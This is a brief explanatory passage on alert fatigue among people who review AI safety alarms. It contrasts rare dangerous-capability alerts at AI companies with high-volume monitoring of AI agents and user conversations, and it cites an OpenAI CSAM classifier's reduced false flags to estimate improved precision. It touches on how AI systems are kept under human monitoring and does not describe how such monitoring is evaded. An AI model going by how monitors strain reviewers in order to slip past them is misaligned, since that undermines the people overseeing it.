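The risk of alert fatigue probably differs a great deal between teams. Three companies announced seven alarms about dangerous abilities over more than a year, which is too few to tire the people reviewing them. Those reviewers are more likely to become complacent, or to lose confidence in alarms that never reach a clear verdict. Alert fatigue is a more realistic concern for teams that monitor AI agents or users' conversations, because they could face thousands of alerts, as security analysts do.

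The closest available measurement is of workload. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that helps organisations find images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Precision must therefore have almost doubled, since there were as many true alarms among about half as many flagged images. Reviewers would have far fewer distressing images to look at unnecessarily. The figure doesn't show whether they would also judge the remaining images more accurately.
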